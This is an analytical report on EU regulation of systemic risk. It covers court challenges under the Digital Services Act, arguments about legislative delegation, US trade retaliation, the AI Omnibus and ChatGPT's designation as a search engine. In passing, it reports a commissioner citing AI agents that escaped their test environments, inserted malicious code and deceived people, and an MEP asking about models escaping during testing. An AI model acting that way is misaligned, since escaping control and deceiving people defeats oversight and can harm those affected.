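A company that challenges its designation can also argue that the provision behind the decision is unlawful, under Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Amazon did this after the Commission designated its store in 2023. The Commission objected that Amazon was really attacking the duties in Articles 34 to 43 of the DSA, which it said had no direct legal connection with the designation. The judges let the case go ahead because the decision applied the threshold of 45 million users in Article 33(1), and crossing that threshold triggers the duties.

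Courts can rule on risk more directly when a fine is challenged. If the Commission fines a platform for a poor risk assessment, the General Court can examine both the evidence and the Commission's reading of Article 34 of the DSA. It can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Act gives model providers the same protection.

Other cases, such as a dispute in Ireland over researchers' access to internal data, would start in national courts. A user could also sue a platform over a feed that promotes self-harm videos, though the law professor Steve Peers, who keeps a list of DSA cases, points out that judges have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against platforms. Any national court can ask the Court of Justice what a provision of EU law means. It must ask if it thinks the provision is invalid, because it can't strike down EU law itself.

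Companies can challenge any decision against them in the EU courts, but people who think the Commission should have acted have few options. ARTICLE 19's *Statement in Intervention* (2024), which the free-expression NGO submitted in a case about the porn site Stripchat, mentions an action against the Commission for failing to designate a platform, but the public would have to supply the evidence. NGOs can also join a case that a company has started. The consumer organisation BEUC joined Amazon's case and pointed out that the store had illegal content. Amazon did not dispute this, and the judges counted it against the company.

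### What the judges have said about systemic risk

Most of the rulings so far concern user numbers or fees:

| Case | Main dispute | What judges said about systemic risk | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando, September 2025 | Whether a shop that sells its own and partners' goods qualifies, and which users count | The Commission need not show that a service actually creates such risks before designating it | Zalando lost and has appealed |
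| Meta and TikTok, September 2025 | How the Commission set supervisory fees | Not at issue | The companies won |
| Amazon, November 2025 | Whether the strictest rules may cover marketplaces | A partial definition, based on scale | Amazon lost; it and the Commission have both appealed |
| NKL Associates (XNXX), 2025 | Interim relief | A passing remark | Main case pending |
| Stripchat, October 2026 | How to count users | Probably little | Stripchat's owner lost and can appeal until late December |

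Amazon argued that banks create systemic risks because their businesses are interconnected, whereas marketplaces are independent of one another and form no "system". The General Court of the European Union replied in *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) that the DSA aims to reduce risks "to society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and companies don't have to be connected to create such risks.

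Palumbo concludes in *What makes a risk “systemic”?* that "systemic" refers to a risk's scale and impact, not its origin in a system. This would answer the question that divided companies and experts at the 2023 workshop, but it goes a little further than the judges did. They rejected the idea that platforms must form a system together, but did not discuss whether a risk has to come from a technical system inside one platform, such as its recommender system.

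The emphasis on scale could also let a platform that moderates badly in a language with few speakers argue that the harm affects too small a part of the EU's population. The argument might fail, because the judges wrote of risks that "could" affect many people and relied on the size of the whole platform. Palumbo adds that the judges did not exclude risks that arise in a single member state.

The judges used Amazon's own rules to show that marketplaces can create the listed risks. Amazon's advertising terms ban political campaigning, discriminatory content and pictures of children in danger, which suggested that advertisers could otherwise post such things. Amazon also claimed, without giving evidence, that dangerous products would not spread faster on a large platform. The judges observed that more users means more people who can buy them. They concluded only that legislators had made no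 "manifest error" in covering large marketplaces, and did not assess how much harm Amazon's store causes.

The judges also left open whether Article 34 lists every systemic risk. Palumbo thinks they treated the list as complete, partly because they mentioned no other risks and avoided the word "include". But the English text of the judgment uses that word to introduce the listed risks. A better explanation, from Stanescu (2026) in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, is that the judges mentioned only the risks relevant to the case. The answer may matter less in practice than it seems, since a company or regulator can fit most new harms under broad headings such as fundamental rights or public health.

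The NKL Associates case provides even less guidance, because an interim order settles only what happens until the main judgment. *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) quotes a passage in which the court mentioned "systemic societal risks" to explain why legislators had applied the strictest rules before the rest of the DSA.

Stripchat's owner, Technius, argued that the site poses none of the dangers that justify the strictest rules, because it hosts no political discussions or echo chambers. ARTICLE 19 replied that abuse and the posting of sexual images without consent are real dangers on such sites. It added that platforms have to assess their own risks first, and that officials can't exempt one in advance. A site with fewer risks has less to do after the assessment.

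The judges seem to have decided the case mainly on other grounds. Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* reports that Technius counted 31.8 million users by excluding people who left the site at once, that the Commission arrived at about 62 million, and that the judges accepted the Commission's method. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) reproduces the judgment's headnote, which lists legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard, but not the freedom to conduct a business, on which Technius had based its argument about risk. The ruling has little effect on the site because the Commission had revoked the designation in 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025).

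### What X's challenge could add

*X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports three separate actions against the fine, one by Elon Musk, one by X.AI Holdings and one by two other X companies. The fine concerned the duties to avoid deceptive design (Article 25), keep a public archive of adverts (Article 39) and give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)), all of which fall outside Articles 34 and 35.

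The case could still produce a ruling on systemic risk if X defends its narrow reading of which research qualifies for data access. The judges may then have to decide what research on systemic risk includes, and therefore what Article 34 covers.

A challenge to a decision like the one against Temu would raise the issue directly. The Commission has also found that AliExpress breached its duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. Among other things, traders could evade the site's safety checks by listing products in the wrong category. A court reviewing such a decision would have to decide how good an assessment or safeguard must be, though in cases about illegal goods it could do so without defining civic discourse.

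### Did legislators hand over too much?

Amazon based its case on its own fundamental rights. Palumbo's article on constitutional limits raises the more basic objection that legislators may not have been entitled to leave the meaning of systemic risk so open. It relies on two doctrines about what the EU's legislature, normally the Parliament and the Council together, can let others decide.

The older doctrine comes from the 1958 judgment *Meroni v High Authority*. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steel producers to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can check their use against objective criteria. The authority may not delegate wide discretion to balance competing aims, because the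 delegate's choices would then replace its own.

In a 2014 case about short selling (betting that a share price will fall), the Court confirmed the importance of objective criteria. It allowed an EU agency to restrict short selling in emergencies because legislation set conditions for doing so and judges could review the agency's decisions.

Article 290 TFEU allows legislators to let the Commission supplement or amend the "non-essential" parts of a law, as the AI Act does with its computing threshold, but they must settle the essential parts themselves. In 2012 the Court applied this distinction to rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had adopted the rules without the full legislative procedure, and they allowed border guards to seize ships, apprehend people and take them elsewhere. The Court annulled them. It held that, regardless of how often guards would use these powers,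 they required political choices between conflicting interests and could restrict fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved.

Palumbo applies the two doctrines in four steps:

1. The DSA and the AI Act protect interests whose meaning is politically contested, such as civic discourse, public security and "society as a whole", and legislators did not define them.
2. Managing risks to these interests requires value choices. A platform can demote lawful disinformation, label it or leave it alone, and no objective standard determines which is right.
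3. Meroni and Article 290 reserve such choices to the legislature, especially when they seriously restrict fundamental rights.
4. Under both laws, companies make these choices and the Commission supervises them. The legislature may therefore have delegated more than the treaties allow.

Palumbo concludes more firmly that this delegation is incompatible with EU constitutional law, but concedes that the delegation's extent depends on how companies and the Commission manage risks in practice, and that the Court has never ruled on political discretion in risk regulation.

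The argument is strongest for lawful speech on platforms. A legislature has already decided which speech is illegal, but a platform that hides a lawful post because of systemic risk relies on its own assessment. The argument applies less well to the AI Act, since model providers don't host public debate. Palumbo compares language models with search engines, because both can make information easier or harder to find. For example, a provider that tries to reduce the risk of manipulation by training its chatbot to avoid a disputed election claim makes much the same kind of choice as a platform that hides a lawful post.

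### How well the argument holds up

A platform could answer that it exercises no public power. The private bodies in Meroni charged other companies money on an authority's behalf. TikTok ranks videos in its own app, as it did before the DSA, and the law gave it no new power over its feed. This objection is a serious difficulty for Palumbo, who replies that risk management also governs users, because platforms restrict lawful speech to meet a legal duty.

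A 2022 judgment on EU copyright rules supports both sides. Poland had challenged a duty that can force platforms to filter uploads. The Court accepted that this duty limits free expression, and that the limit results from the law and not just from platforms' control of their own services. But it upheld the rules and agreed that legislators may use open terms and let companies choose their methods. The copyright rules at least target material that infringes someone's legal rights, whereas no legislature has decided how often, for example, a lawful video about loneliness may appear in a teenager's feed.

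Defenders of the system can also point out that the courts sometimes rule against the Commission. The General Court annulled the supervisory fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (De la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*). According to Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission’s decision setting TikTok's supervisory fee*, the Commission had set its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act because the Commission had not proved its case.

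These rulings show that judges can control the Commission's procedures and evidence. Such control helps much less if the Commission finds that a feed damages civic discourse, because there is no agreed standard for checking that finding. Judges also have little to review when a platform hides lawful posts as a precaution.

The judges in Amazon's case would have overturned the legislature's choice only if it had been "manifestly inappropriate". Stanescu sees such light review as typical of systemic-risk law, in finance as well as in the DSA. But the judges were reviewing a political choice by legislators, so the Commission can't count on equally light review when it fines a company.

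Broad duties are common elsewhere in EU law. ARTICLE 19, in a statement by the legal scholar Martin Husovec, mentions data protection and finance, where companies have long had to manage risks. It argues that the general duties do not violate a company's rights, and that only specific measures the Commission imposes could. In Amazon's case, a German trade association complained that Articles 34 to 37 of the DSA were vague. The judges answered that the association had not shown how vagueness would stop the rules from protecting consumers, so the question of delegation remains open.

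Palumbo accepts that open-ended duties are common but argues that most of them protect interests people can measure or define. This overstates the difference between those duties and the systemic-risk duties. EU law has for decades let member states restrict trade and movement between them on grounds of public health and public security, and there is plenty of case law on both. The new concepts are civic discourse and "society as a whole".

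Judges could avoid the problem by adopting Husovec's reading of Articles 34 and 35. As Palumbo describes it, the articles create only a "limited risk management" regime, which the Commission cannot use to demand new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. Under this reading, the Commission could tell a platform to give viewing time less weight in its ranking, but not to demote a lawful political opinion. EU judges generally prefer an interpretation that keeps a law valid, so they are more likely to adopt such a limit than to strike down the whole regime.

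Palumbo objects that neutral measures can also affect speech, and that platforms may restrict lawful posts without any order from the Commission. Meta's 2024 report on Facebook already presents such restrictions as risk mitigation. But if Meta acts on its own initiative, its choice is harder to describe as delegated. Palumbo's argument is therefore a more convincing reason to limit what the Commission may demand than to annul Articles 34 and 35.

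### How the prospect of a lawsuit affects regulators

When the Commission prepared the DSA, it considered selecting platforms by their effects on society and the economy. It decided against this because case-by-case assessment could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and costlier. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, who directs a trade-policy think tank, told Courthouse News that the law now treats the number of users as a proxy for systemic risk, even for businesses that have little in common with attention-based platforms. The criticism is fair, but the simple threshold has also made designations easier to defend in court.

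Articles 34 and 35 contain no comparable number, so the Commission has to be careful about which cases it takes to a final decision. Its decisions against Temu, AliExpress and X concern illegal goods or fairly precise duties, not disinformation. Its preliminary case on TikTok's feed targets how the app ranks lawful videos rather than the videos themselves, and could survive even Husovec's narrow reading.

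A regulator worried about losing in court would probably act this way, but that doesn't prove the worry was decisive. Harm from illegal goods is also easier to prove, and outsiders don't know which cases the Commission considered and dropped. Whatever the reason, platforms still largely decide for themselves what harms civic discourse.

Suing has done little to delay companies' compliance. Amazon sued in 2023 and its case was still on appeal in late 2026, but it had to comply in the meantime. A judge did suspend one obligation, to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the suspension in March 2024. Pornhub and XVideos failed to obtain similar suspensions.

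The AI Office is under the same pressure to choose a safe first case. It would have a fairly easy case against a provider that reported a serious incident weeks late. But if it acted against a provider that left discrimination out of its risk assessment, it would have to defend its reading of "specific" before judges who have never interpreted the word.

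## How governments and lawmakers change the terms

Courts can correct the Commission only after it has acted. Legislators can change the law it applies, and foreign governments can retaliate when the Commission enforces it. The United States has no role in the risk procedures of the DSA or the AI Act, but since 2025 it has responded to EU action against American companies with tariff threats and travel bans.

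### Tariff threats and travel bans

Most of the trade threats concern the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies. Others, such as the June 2026 threat described in PBS's *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*, concern taxes on digital services. The United States attacks the DSA mainly as censorship.

In August 2025 President Trump threatened "substantial tariffs and export restrictions on chips" against countries that hinder American digital companies, according to Fortune (2025). The week before, the EU and the United States had agreed to cap most US tariffs on EU goods at 15%, in a joint statement that barely mentioned digital services. The Commission denied targeting American firms. As its main evidence, quoted in Reuters' *EU rejects Trump's claim of unfair digital rules targeting US tech* (2025), it cited the last three DSA enforcement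 decisions, which concerned the Chinese-owned AliExpress, Temu and TikTok and imposed no fines.

The first fine, in December 2025, went to X, an American company. Later that month, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists SAP and Mistral AI among the companies the office named. Mistral, a European model provider that had signed the Code of Practice, therefore faced a possible US penalty over how the EU regulates its American competitors.

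On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, the former commissioner; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who lead the German group HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them leading figures of a "global censorship-industrial complex" (ABA Journal). The department said it might add more names, according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*.

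The official reasons have little to do with systemic risk assessments. PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* reports that the US cited Breton's August 2024 letter to Elon Musk. The Commission had distanced itself from the letter at the time, and Breton had been out of office for more than a year when the US barred him. DW reports that the State Department objected to HateAid's role as a "trusted flagger" under the DSA. Platforms must prioritise trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content, a separate duty from assessing risks under Article 34.

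The Commission condemned the bans and defended its "sovereign right to regulate". France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the DSA did not apply outside the EU.

In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" from the EU on digital regulation (The Korea Times (2026)). That month he also confirmed talks with the Commission on the DMA, "really for the first time ever", as quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours retaliation.

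The dispute escalated in July, when 25 Republican members of Congress asked for trade investigations, mainly because of the DMA (Foo (2026), in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under that law. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, and said the penalties would be "entirely" reversed (Hallam (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*).

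American companies have mostly welcomed this support. After its fine, Google said it had raised concerns about the Commission's recent decisions and appreciated "engagement by the administration", according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, have also repeated the US government's complaint that the EU gives other countries a blueprint for targeting US businesses. These statements show that the companies and their government want similar things, but they don't show what either side asked of the other.

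### Did enforcement slow down?

If the threats had stopped enforcement, it should show in what the Commission did after each of them:

| US pressure | Later steps under the DSA and the AI Act |
|---|---|
| December 2025: threat to European firms, visa bans | January 2026: investigation of Grok on X |
| April 2026: Greer seeks "outcomes" | May: €200 million fine on Temu |
| July 2026: Trump announces a tariff investigation | August: AI Office sends its first requests for information |
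| October 2026: US links steel tariffs to the DMA | November: preliminary findings on TikTok's feed; December: preliminary findings on Meta's scam adverts |

The Commission did not stop. Even supporters of American pressure complain that it has had little effect. In ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), Rodrigo Balbontin says that EU policymakers "either don't listen or don't care".

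It is harder to rule out that the Commission has delayed or softened enforcement. Its only final decisions on systemic risk concern Temu and AliExpress, which are Chinese-owned. It fined X for breaking transparency rules, and has been investigating it over disinformation since December 2023 without reaching a decision on systemic risk. This record could be used to argue that the Commission goes easier on American companies.

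No public document shows that the Commission delayed or weakened a DSA case because of the United States. The Commission was also slow to reach findings on TikTok's "rabbit hole" effects, and TikTok has a Chinese owner. Cases about illegal goods, such as the one against Temu, are easier to prove regardless of who owns the platform. The Temu case took at least 16 months, whereas the Grok case had been open for less than a year by early December 2026.

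The best evidence that the threats reach decision-makers concerns the DMA. In October, POLITICO reported that Washington had again warned that it would not lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless the EU softened DMA enforcement (quoted in Penfrat, 2026). The report, based on two people with knowledge of the matter, also said the Commission had relayed the warning to national governments. The Commission declined to comment. A government with a large steel industry now has a reason to urge caution on digital cases, though nobody has shown that any government has done so.

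American pressure may also affect how companies describe risk. LinkedIn dropped commitments from its second published assessment, and Digital Watch presented this as part of a political shift among US platforms. If that is right, US politics changed how a European risk was described without any decision by the Commission. LinkedIn could also have had commercial reasons.

The United States has helped spread a broad reading of systemic risk, because a House of Representatives committee published the decision against X and applicants for data can now quote it.

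### What the AI Omnibus changed

EU legislators can change the rules much more directly. The European Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Member states' governments approved it in the Council on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law's publication to 24 July, which happened to be the day of Trump's tariff announcement.

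The Omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that are designated services or part of one. The AI Office is also solely responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, with exceptions for areas such as border management and the courts. The Commission proposed centralising this oversight. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the amended text, includes the extension to corporate groups. The final text is a compromise with the Council, so the summary cannot show who first asked for each change.

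For Grok on X, one institution therefore enforces both the DSA and the AI Act's rules for the chatbot and its underlying model. When the AI Office investigates the chatbot, it can inspect premises in the EU, question staff and seal records. It can accept binding commitments, much as the Commission does under the DSA. It can also act on a complaint from any person or organisation, which matters to NGOs because they have no formal right to complain about a model.

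These new powers cover AI systems, but to examine the model behind the chatbot, the AI Office still relies on requests for information and technical evaluations. It therefore cannot use an inspection of X's offices to check a systemic risk assessment under Article 55.

The Omnibus also limits the use of evidence across the two laws. Recital 32 allows the Commission's DSA officials to ask the AI Office for its opinion, but officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X gave DSA investigators its internal tests of Grok, the AI Office would need X's consent to rely on them or would have to request them again. This keeps evidence that a company provides for one purpose from being used for another without its consent, but it also makes it harder for officials to assess a chatbot and its model together.

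The Omnibus bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic, non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people, so addressing this harm no longer depends on how anyone interprets systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the ban takes effect in December 2026. The ban applies to systems intended for this purpose, and to general chatbots if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

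For a chatbot, the argument that sexual deepfakes are not "specific" to advanced models no longer matters, because regulators can ask directly whether the safeguards were adequate. The ban appears in Parliament's summary of the amended text. The preamble cites the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason for the ban and doesn't mention Grok, though the Grok scandal had broken only months earlier and probably made the ban easier to pass.

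### What the Omnibus left alone

The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the systemic-risk rules for models, or postpone the AI Office's powers over model providers. Lawmakers who wanted to weaken the systemic-risk rules had an obvious opportunity to do so, but either did not try or did not succeed.

Lawmakers did make a smaller change, removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity in the EU. The Commission can now only publish its view of whether a code is adequate. According to the preamble, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect anyway. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, can therefore be more confident that the Commission won't turn the Code's four mandatory risks into general law by this route.

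A postponement elsewhere in the Act may matter more. When the drafting experts took discrimination off the Code's mandatory list, they relied partly on the Act's rules for finished AI systems to address it. Those rules were due to cover recruitment software from August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027. According to the preamble, this was because technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were late. A biased model can now reach recruiters for another 16 months before the rules apply.

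The Omnibus partly compensates by allowing model providers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This makes it harder for providers to claim that privacy law prevents them from measuring discrimination, although the permission doesn't require them to test for bias.

Legislators also promised the AI Office "adequate resources", but they gave no figure and made the funding subject to the normal budget procedure. The Office needs the money because it has a small staff and more systems to supervise.

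### Parliament's critics and an international monitor

MEPs can also press the Commission to use the powers it already has. After the Hugging Face breach, Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk reports that Voss thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes and accused it of neglecting liability for harm caused by AI. Other MEPs have proposed liability rules that would let people claim compensation, which would give providers a financial reason to look for risks that no regulator has named.

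This criticism has had little documented effect so far. The AI Office had sent its first requests for information before Voss's remarks appeared, so his remarks can't have prompted them. Sergey Lagodinsky demanded clarity on models that escape during testing but got no firm answer. MEPs claimed gains in the final Code, but NGOs had asked for similar changes.

According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times found in September 2026 that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. It also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed implementation of the AI Act. This is better evidence of hesitation than anything known about individual DSA cases, but it mostly concerns future and delayed rules, not a decision to overlook a particular systemic risk.

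The Commission has been bolder abroad, where it supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. But she promised to keep seeking an agreement, citing AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

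The proposal has not yet changed what any provider must assess. A monitoring body could still affect the AI Act, because the drafters of codes have to consider international approaches. If the body regularly reported on agents escaping control, drafters could hardly ignore that risk in a future code. Virkkunen's examples all concern control and security, so discrimination might again receive less attention.

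### Diplomacy, democracy or interference?

ITIF supports retaliation because it believes the EU discriminates against American firms, and governments have long defended their exporters against foreign rules they consider unfair. The Republican lawmakers asked why the DMA covers Apple, Meta and Amazon but not Temu or AliExpress. Their complaint is much weaker against the DSA, because the Commission has ruled against both Chinese marketplaces under that law.

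Griffin's account of risk in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* better supports treating political pressure as normal. If deciding what harms civic discourse always involves value judgments, elected politicians have at least as good a claim to make them as a platform's lawyers. Voss and Lagodinsky were doing their job as MEPs, and the Omnibus went through a public vote.

The objection is that a risk finding also has to rest on facts, and US steel prices have no bearing on whether Meta properly assessed scam adverts. A company that gets a case dropped through a tariff threat also escapes the procedure that its critics and competitors have to follow. Travel bans can frighten the outsiders whose evidence regulators depend on. The Center for Countering Digital Hate kept publishing on the DSA after the ban on its chief executive, but a smaller group might not.

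The same objection applies to European politicians. Griffin notes that when Breton urged platforms to act on Hamas-related content in 2023, critics, reportedly including the Commission's own staff, feared he was encouraging companies to suppress speech for political reasons.

Legally, changing a general rule differs from trying to decide a particular case. Parliament and the Council may ban nudification apps or repeal Article 34, but neither they nor the White House should determine whether the evidence against X is sufficient. A politician can still influence a case without mentioning it, by making Commission staff aware of the consequences of a fine. The Commission could make this easier to detect by publishing its reasons when it drops or narrows an investigation. If it closed the disinformation part of its Meta case with a two-line statement, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence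 was weak or the Commission feared tariffs.

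## ChatGPT, where the two laws meet

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a search engine under the DSA's strictest rules. This brought another American product under those rules about five weeks after President Trump announced a tariff investigation over EU tech fines. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* also covers two platforms, the discussion site Reddit and the gaming service Roblox.

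ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to become a designated service in its own right. OpenAI already had duties under the AI Act for the models behind it, so the company must now assess "systemic risks" under two definitions for what most users would consider one product.

### Ten months from the count to the decision

The DSA requires search engines to publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, which searches the web before the model answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million monthly users as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the 45 million threshold. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million.

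The Commission then had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that language models might fall under the DSA but that this needed a "case-by-case" analysis (GDN Online). On 2 February 2026, Henna Virkkunen told MEPs in writing that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March, according to *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (Stieffatre, 2026). The Commission missed that target and was still assessing the classification in late April, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). It decided four months later.

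OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest count as 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, which still excludes people who only chat.

### A search engine, a platform or both

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Vermeulen and Lemoine of AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on data rights, argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would meet this definition once it had access to the web. The words "in any format" support their argument because ChatGPT answers in prose rather than a list of links.

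Recital 119 of the AI Act gives the example of a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer. A recital in a later law can't change the DSA's definition of a search engine, but this one shows that EU legislators also thought the definition could cover such a chatbot.

Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi make a similar case in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). They point out that the Commission put substance over form when it decided who counted as the provider of X, and they want it to treat chatbots the same way. They are less convincing when they make designation depend on proof of systemic risk and offer publishers' lost traffic as evidence. The General Court held in Zalando's case that the Commission needs no such proof.

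The main objection is that a search engine gives users access to other people's content, whereas ChatGPT writes its own. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* raises this doubt and adds that generative AI did not yet matter much when legislators wrote the definitions in 2022. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that chatbots are not hosting services either. Hosting services, the wider category that includes platforms, store information that users provide, but a chatbot's text is produced by the model.

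Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that users do provide something, namely their prompts and their "custom GPTs", which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files and can publish for others. A published custom GPT is a lot like a post on a platform, since any registered user can find it. Prompts are different because the public can't see them, and even a shared conversation reaches only people with the link. They conclude that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both.

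They go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it does not search, because the model retrieves knowledge from its parameters much as Google retrieves pages from an index. This is the weakest part of their argument, since they concede that nobody can trace such an answer to a specific source, and search engines normally show where their results come from.

The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". It seems to mean a chatbot that also searches the web, which is not the hybrid that Lorente and Gardhouse meant. The Commission doesn't mention custom GPTs in the explanation in its full press release.

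### What the label changes

Article 34 lists the same four risk areas for platforms and search engines, so the label did not change them. The label does affect which part of the product the assessment starts from and which other duties OpenAI has.

An assessment of ChatGPT as a search engine would naturally start with how it selects, ranks and cites its sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI must therefore also assess media pluralism, including how visible publishers are in its answers. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT sent people to news websites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. The Verfassungsblog article cites research that puts click-through rates from chatbots 95.7% below those of traditional search. An assessment that included only the first figure would look reassuring, but both can be true, because a chatbot with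 many more users can send publishers more visitors while replacing far more visits than it creates.

If the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a platform, custom GPTs would have been the first concern. Suppose a user publishes one that coaches people through extreme diets. OpenAI would have had to examine how teenagers find it, much as TikTok has to examine how its feed spreads videos about body image. The DSA's articles on protecting minors and on deceptive design, which bind only platforms, would also have applied. The Commission wrote its guidelines on minors for platforms too, so OpenAI can say they are not addressed to it.

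In practice, however, the Commission would have had to establish that more than 45 million Europeans use custom GPTs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many do.

It may also have worried about liability. Platforms are generally not liable for illegal material that users upload unless they know about it. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content. That would have benefited OpenAI considerably. But the search engine label doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the DSA treats search engines as intermediaries too. EU judges have held that a hosting service can lose its protection when it stops being neutral towards the content, and a company whose model writes every sentence would struggle to show that it is neutral.

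### Does the designation cover the chat?

If someone asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, the answer should now fall under the DSA, but according to The Next Web, a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Users can't easily tell the two apart, since the model starts searches automatically. Lorente and Gardhouse say 46% of queries use search, but for that figure they cite a Forbes article about company culture.

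The answer may depend on whether the chat function is a "related system" under Article 34, a question Grok also raises for X. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it could be, but they also mention a precedent against that view, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging.

Snapchat is only loosely comparable. Its users write the messages they send each other, whereas ChatGPT generates both its search answers and its conversational replies. It would be odd to assess how ChatGPT summarises a web page about self-harm but ignore what it tells the same user two messages later. But a term that covered everything in the same app would make the precedent hard to explain.

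The Commission has not made clear how far OpenAI's duties cover conversations with ChatGPT. Its press release mentions powers to examine the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system", which leaves open whether such a system exists. The Commission had not published the designation decision by early September, when The Next Web described the scope of those duties as guesswork. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish MEP who helped negotiate the DSA, has asked the Commission for clarity. She thinks emotional dependency and manipulative design in the chatbot fall outside the DSA's strictest duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now is more hopeful and sees the designation as a chance to examine design decisions.

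The Grok investigation could provide an answer first. If the Commission finds that Grok is a related system of X, as Vergnolle argues it may be, it will be harder to say that ChatGPT's conversational function is unrelated to its search function. The cases differ, though, because Grok is built into a social network. A Commission source told Stieffatre in February that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been too.

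### Three risks under both laws

| Risk | Under the DSA | Under the AI Act | Who would define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False election information | Covered by the area on elections, at least when ChatGPT searches the web | Covered if the model enables large-scale manipulation; ordinary errors probably don't count | OpenAI first, then mainly the Commission's DSA officials |
| Harm to a distressed minor | Covered by the area on minors and well-being, if the chat function counts | Not a mandatory risk in the Code; OpenAI must look into it but may decide it is not systemic | OpenAI, unless the Commission settles the status of the chat function or the AI Office objects |
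| Help with a cyberattack | Probably covered by public security | Mandatory under the Code, as cyber offence | The Code's drafters named it; OpenAI sets the risk tiers and the AI Office can challenge them |

A wrong polling date is a simple example of the first risk. Under the DSA, OpenAI would have to consider how often ChatGPT gives wrong dates and how many voters see them. Commission officials can compare the answer with the Commission's election guidelines. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the format adds to the danger, because a user who gets one confidently worded answer has less reason to compare sources. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions the "facilitation of disinformation", but a model's mistake doesn't help anyone to deceive. The AI Act becomes relevant when someone uses the model to mislead large numbers of voters.

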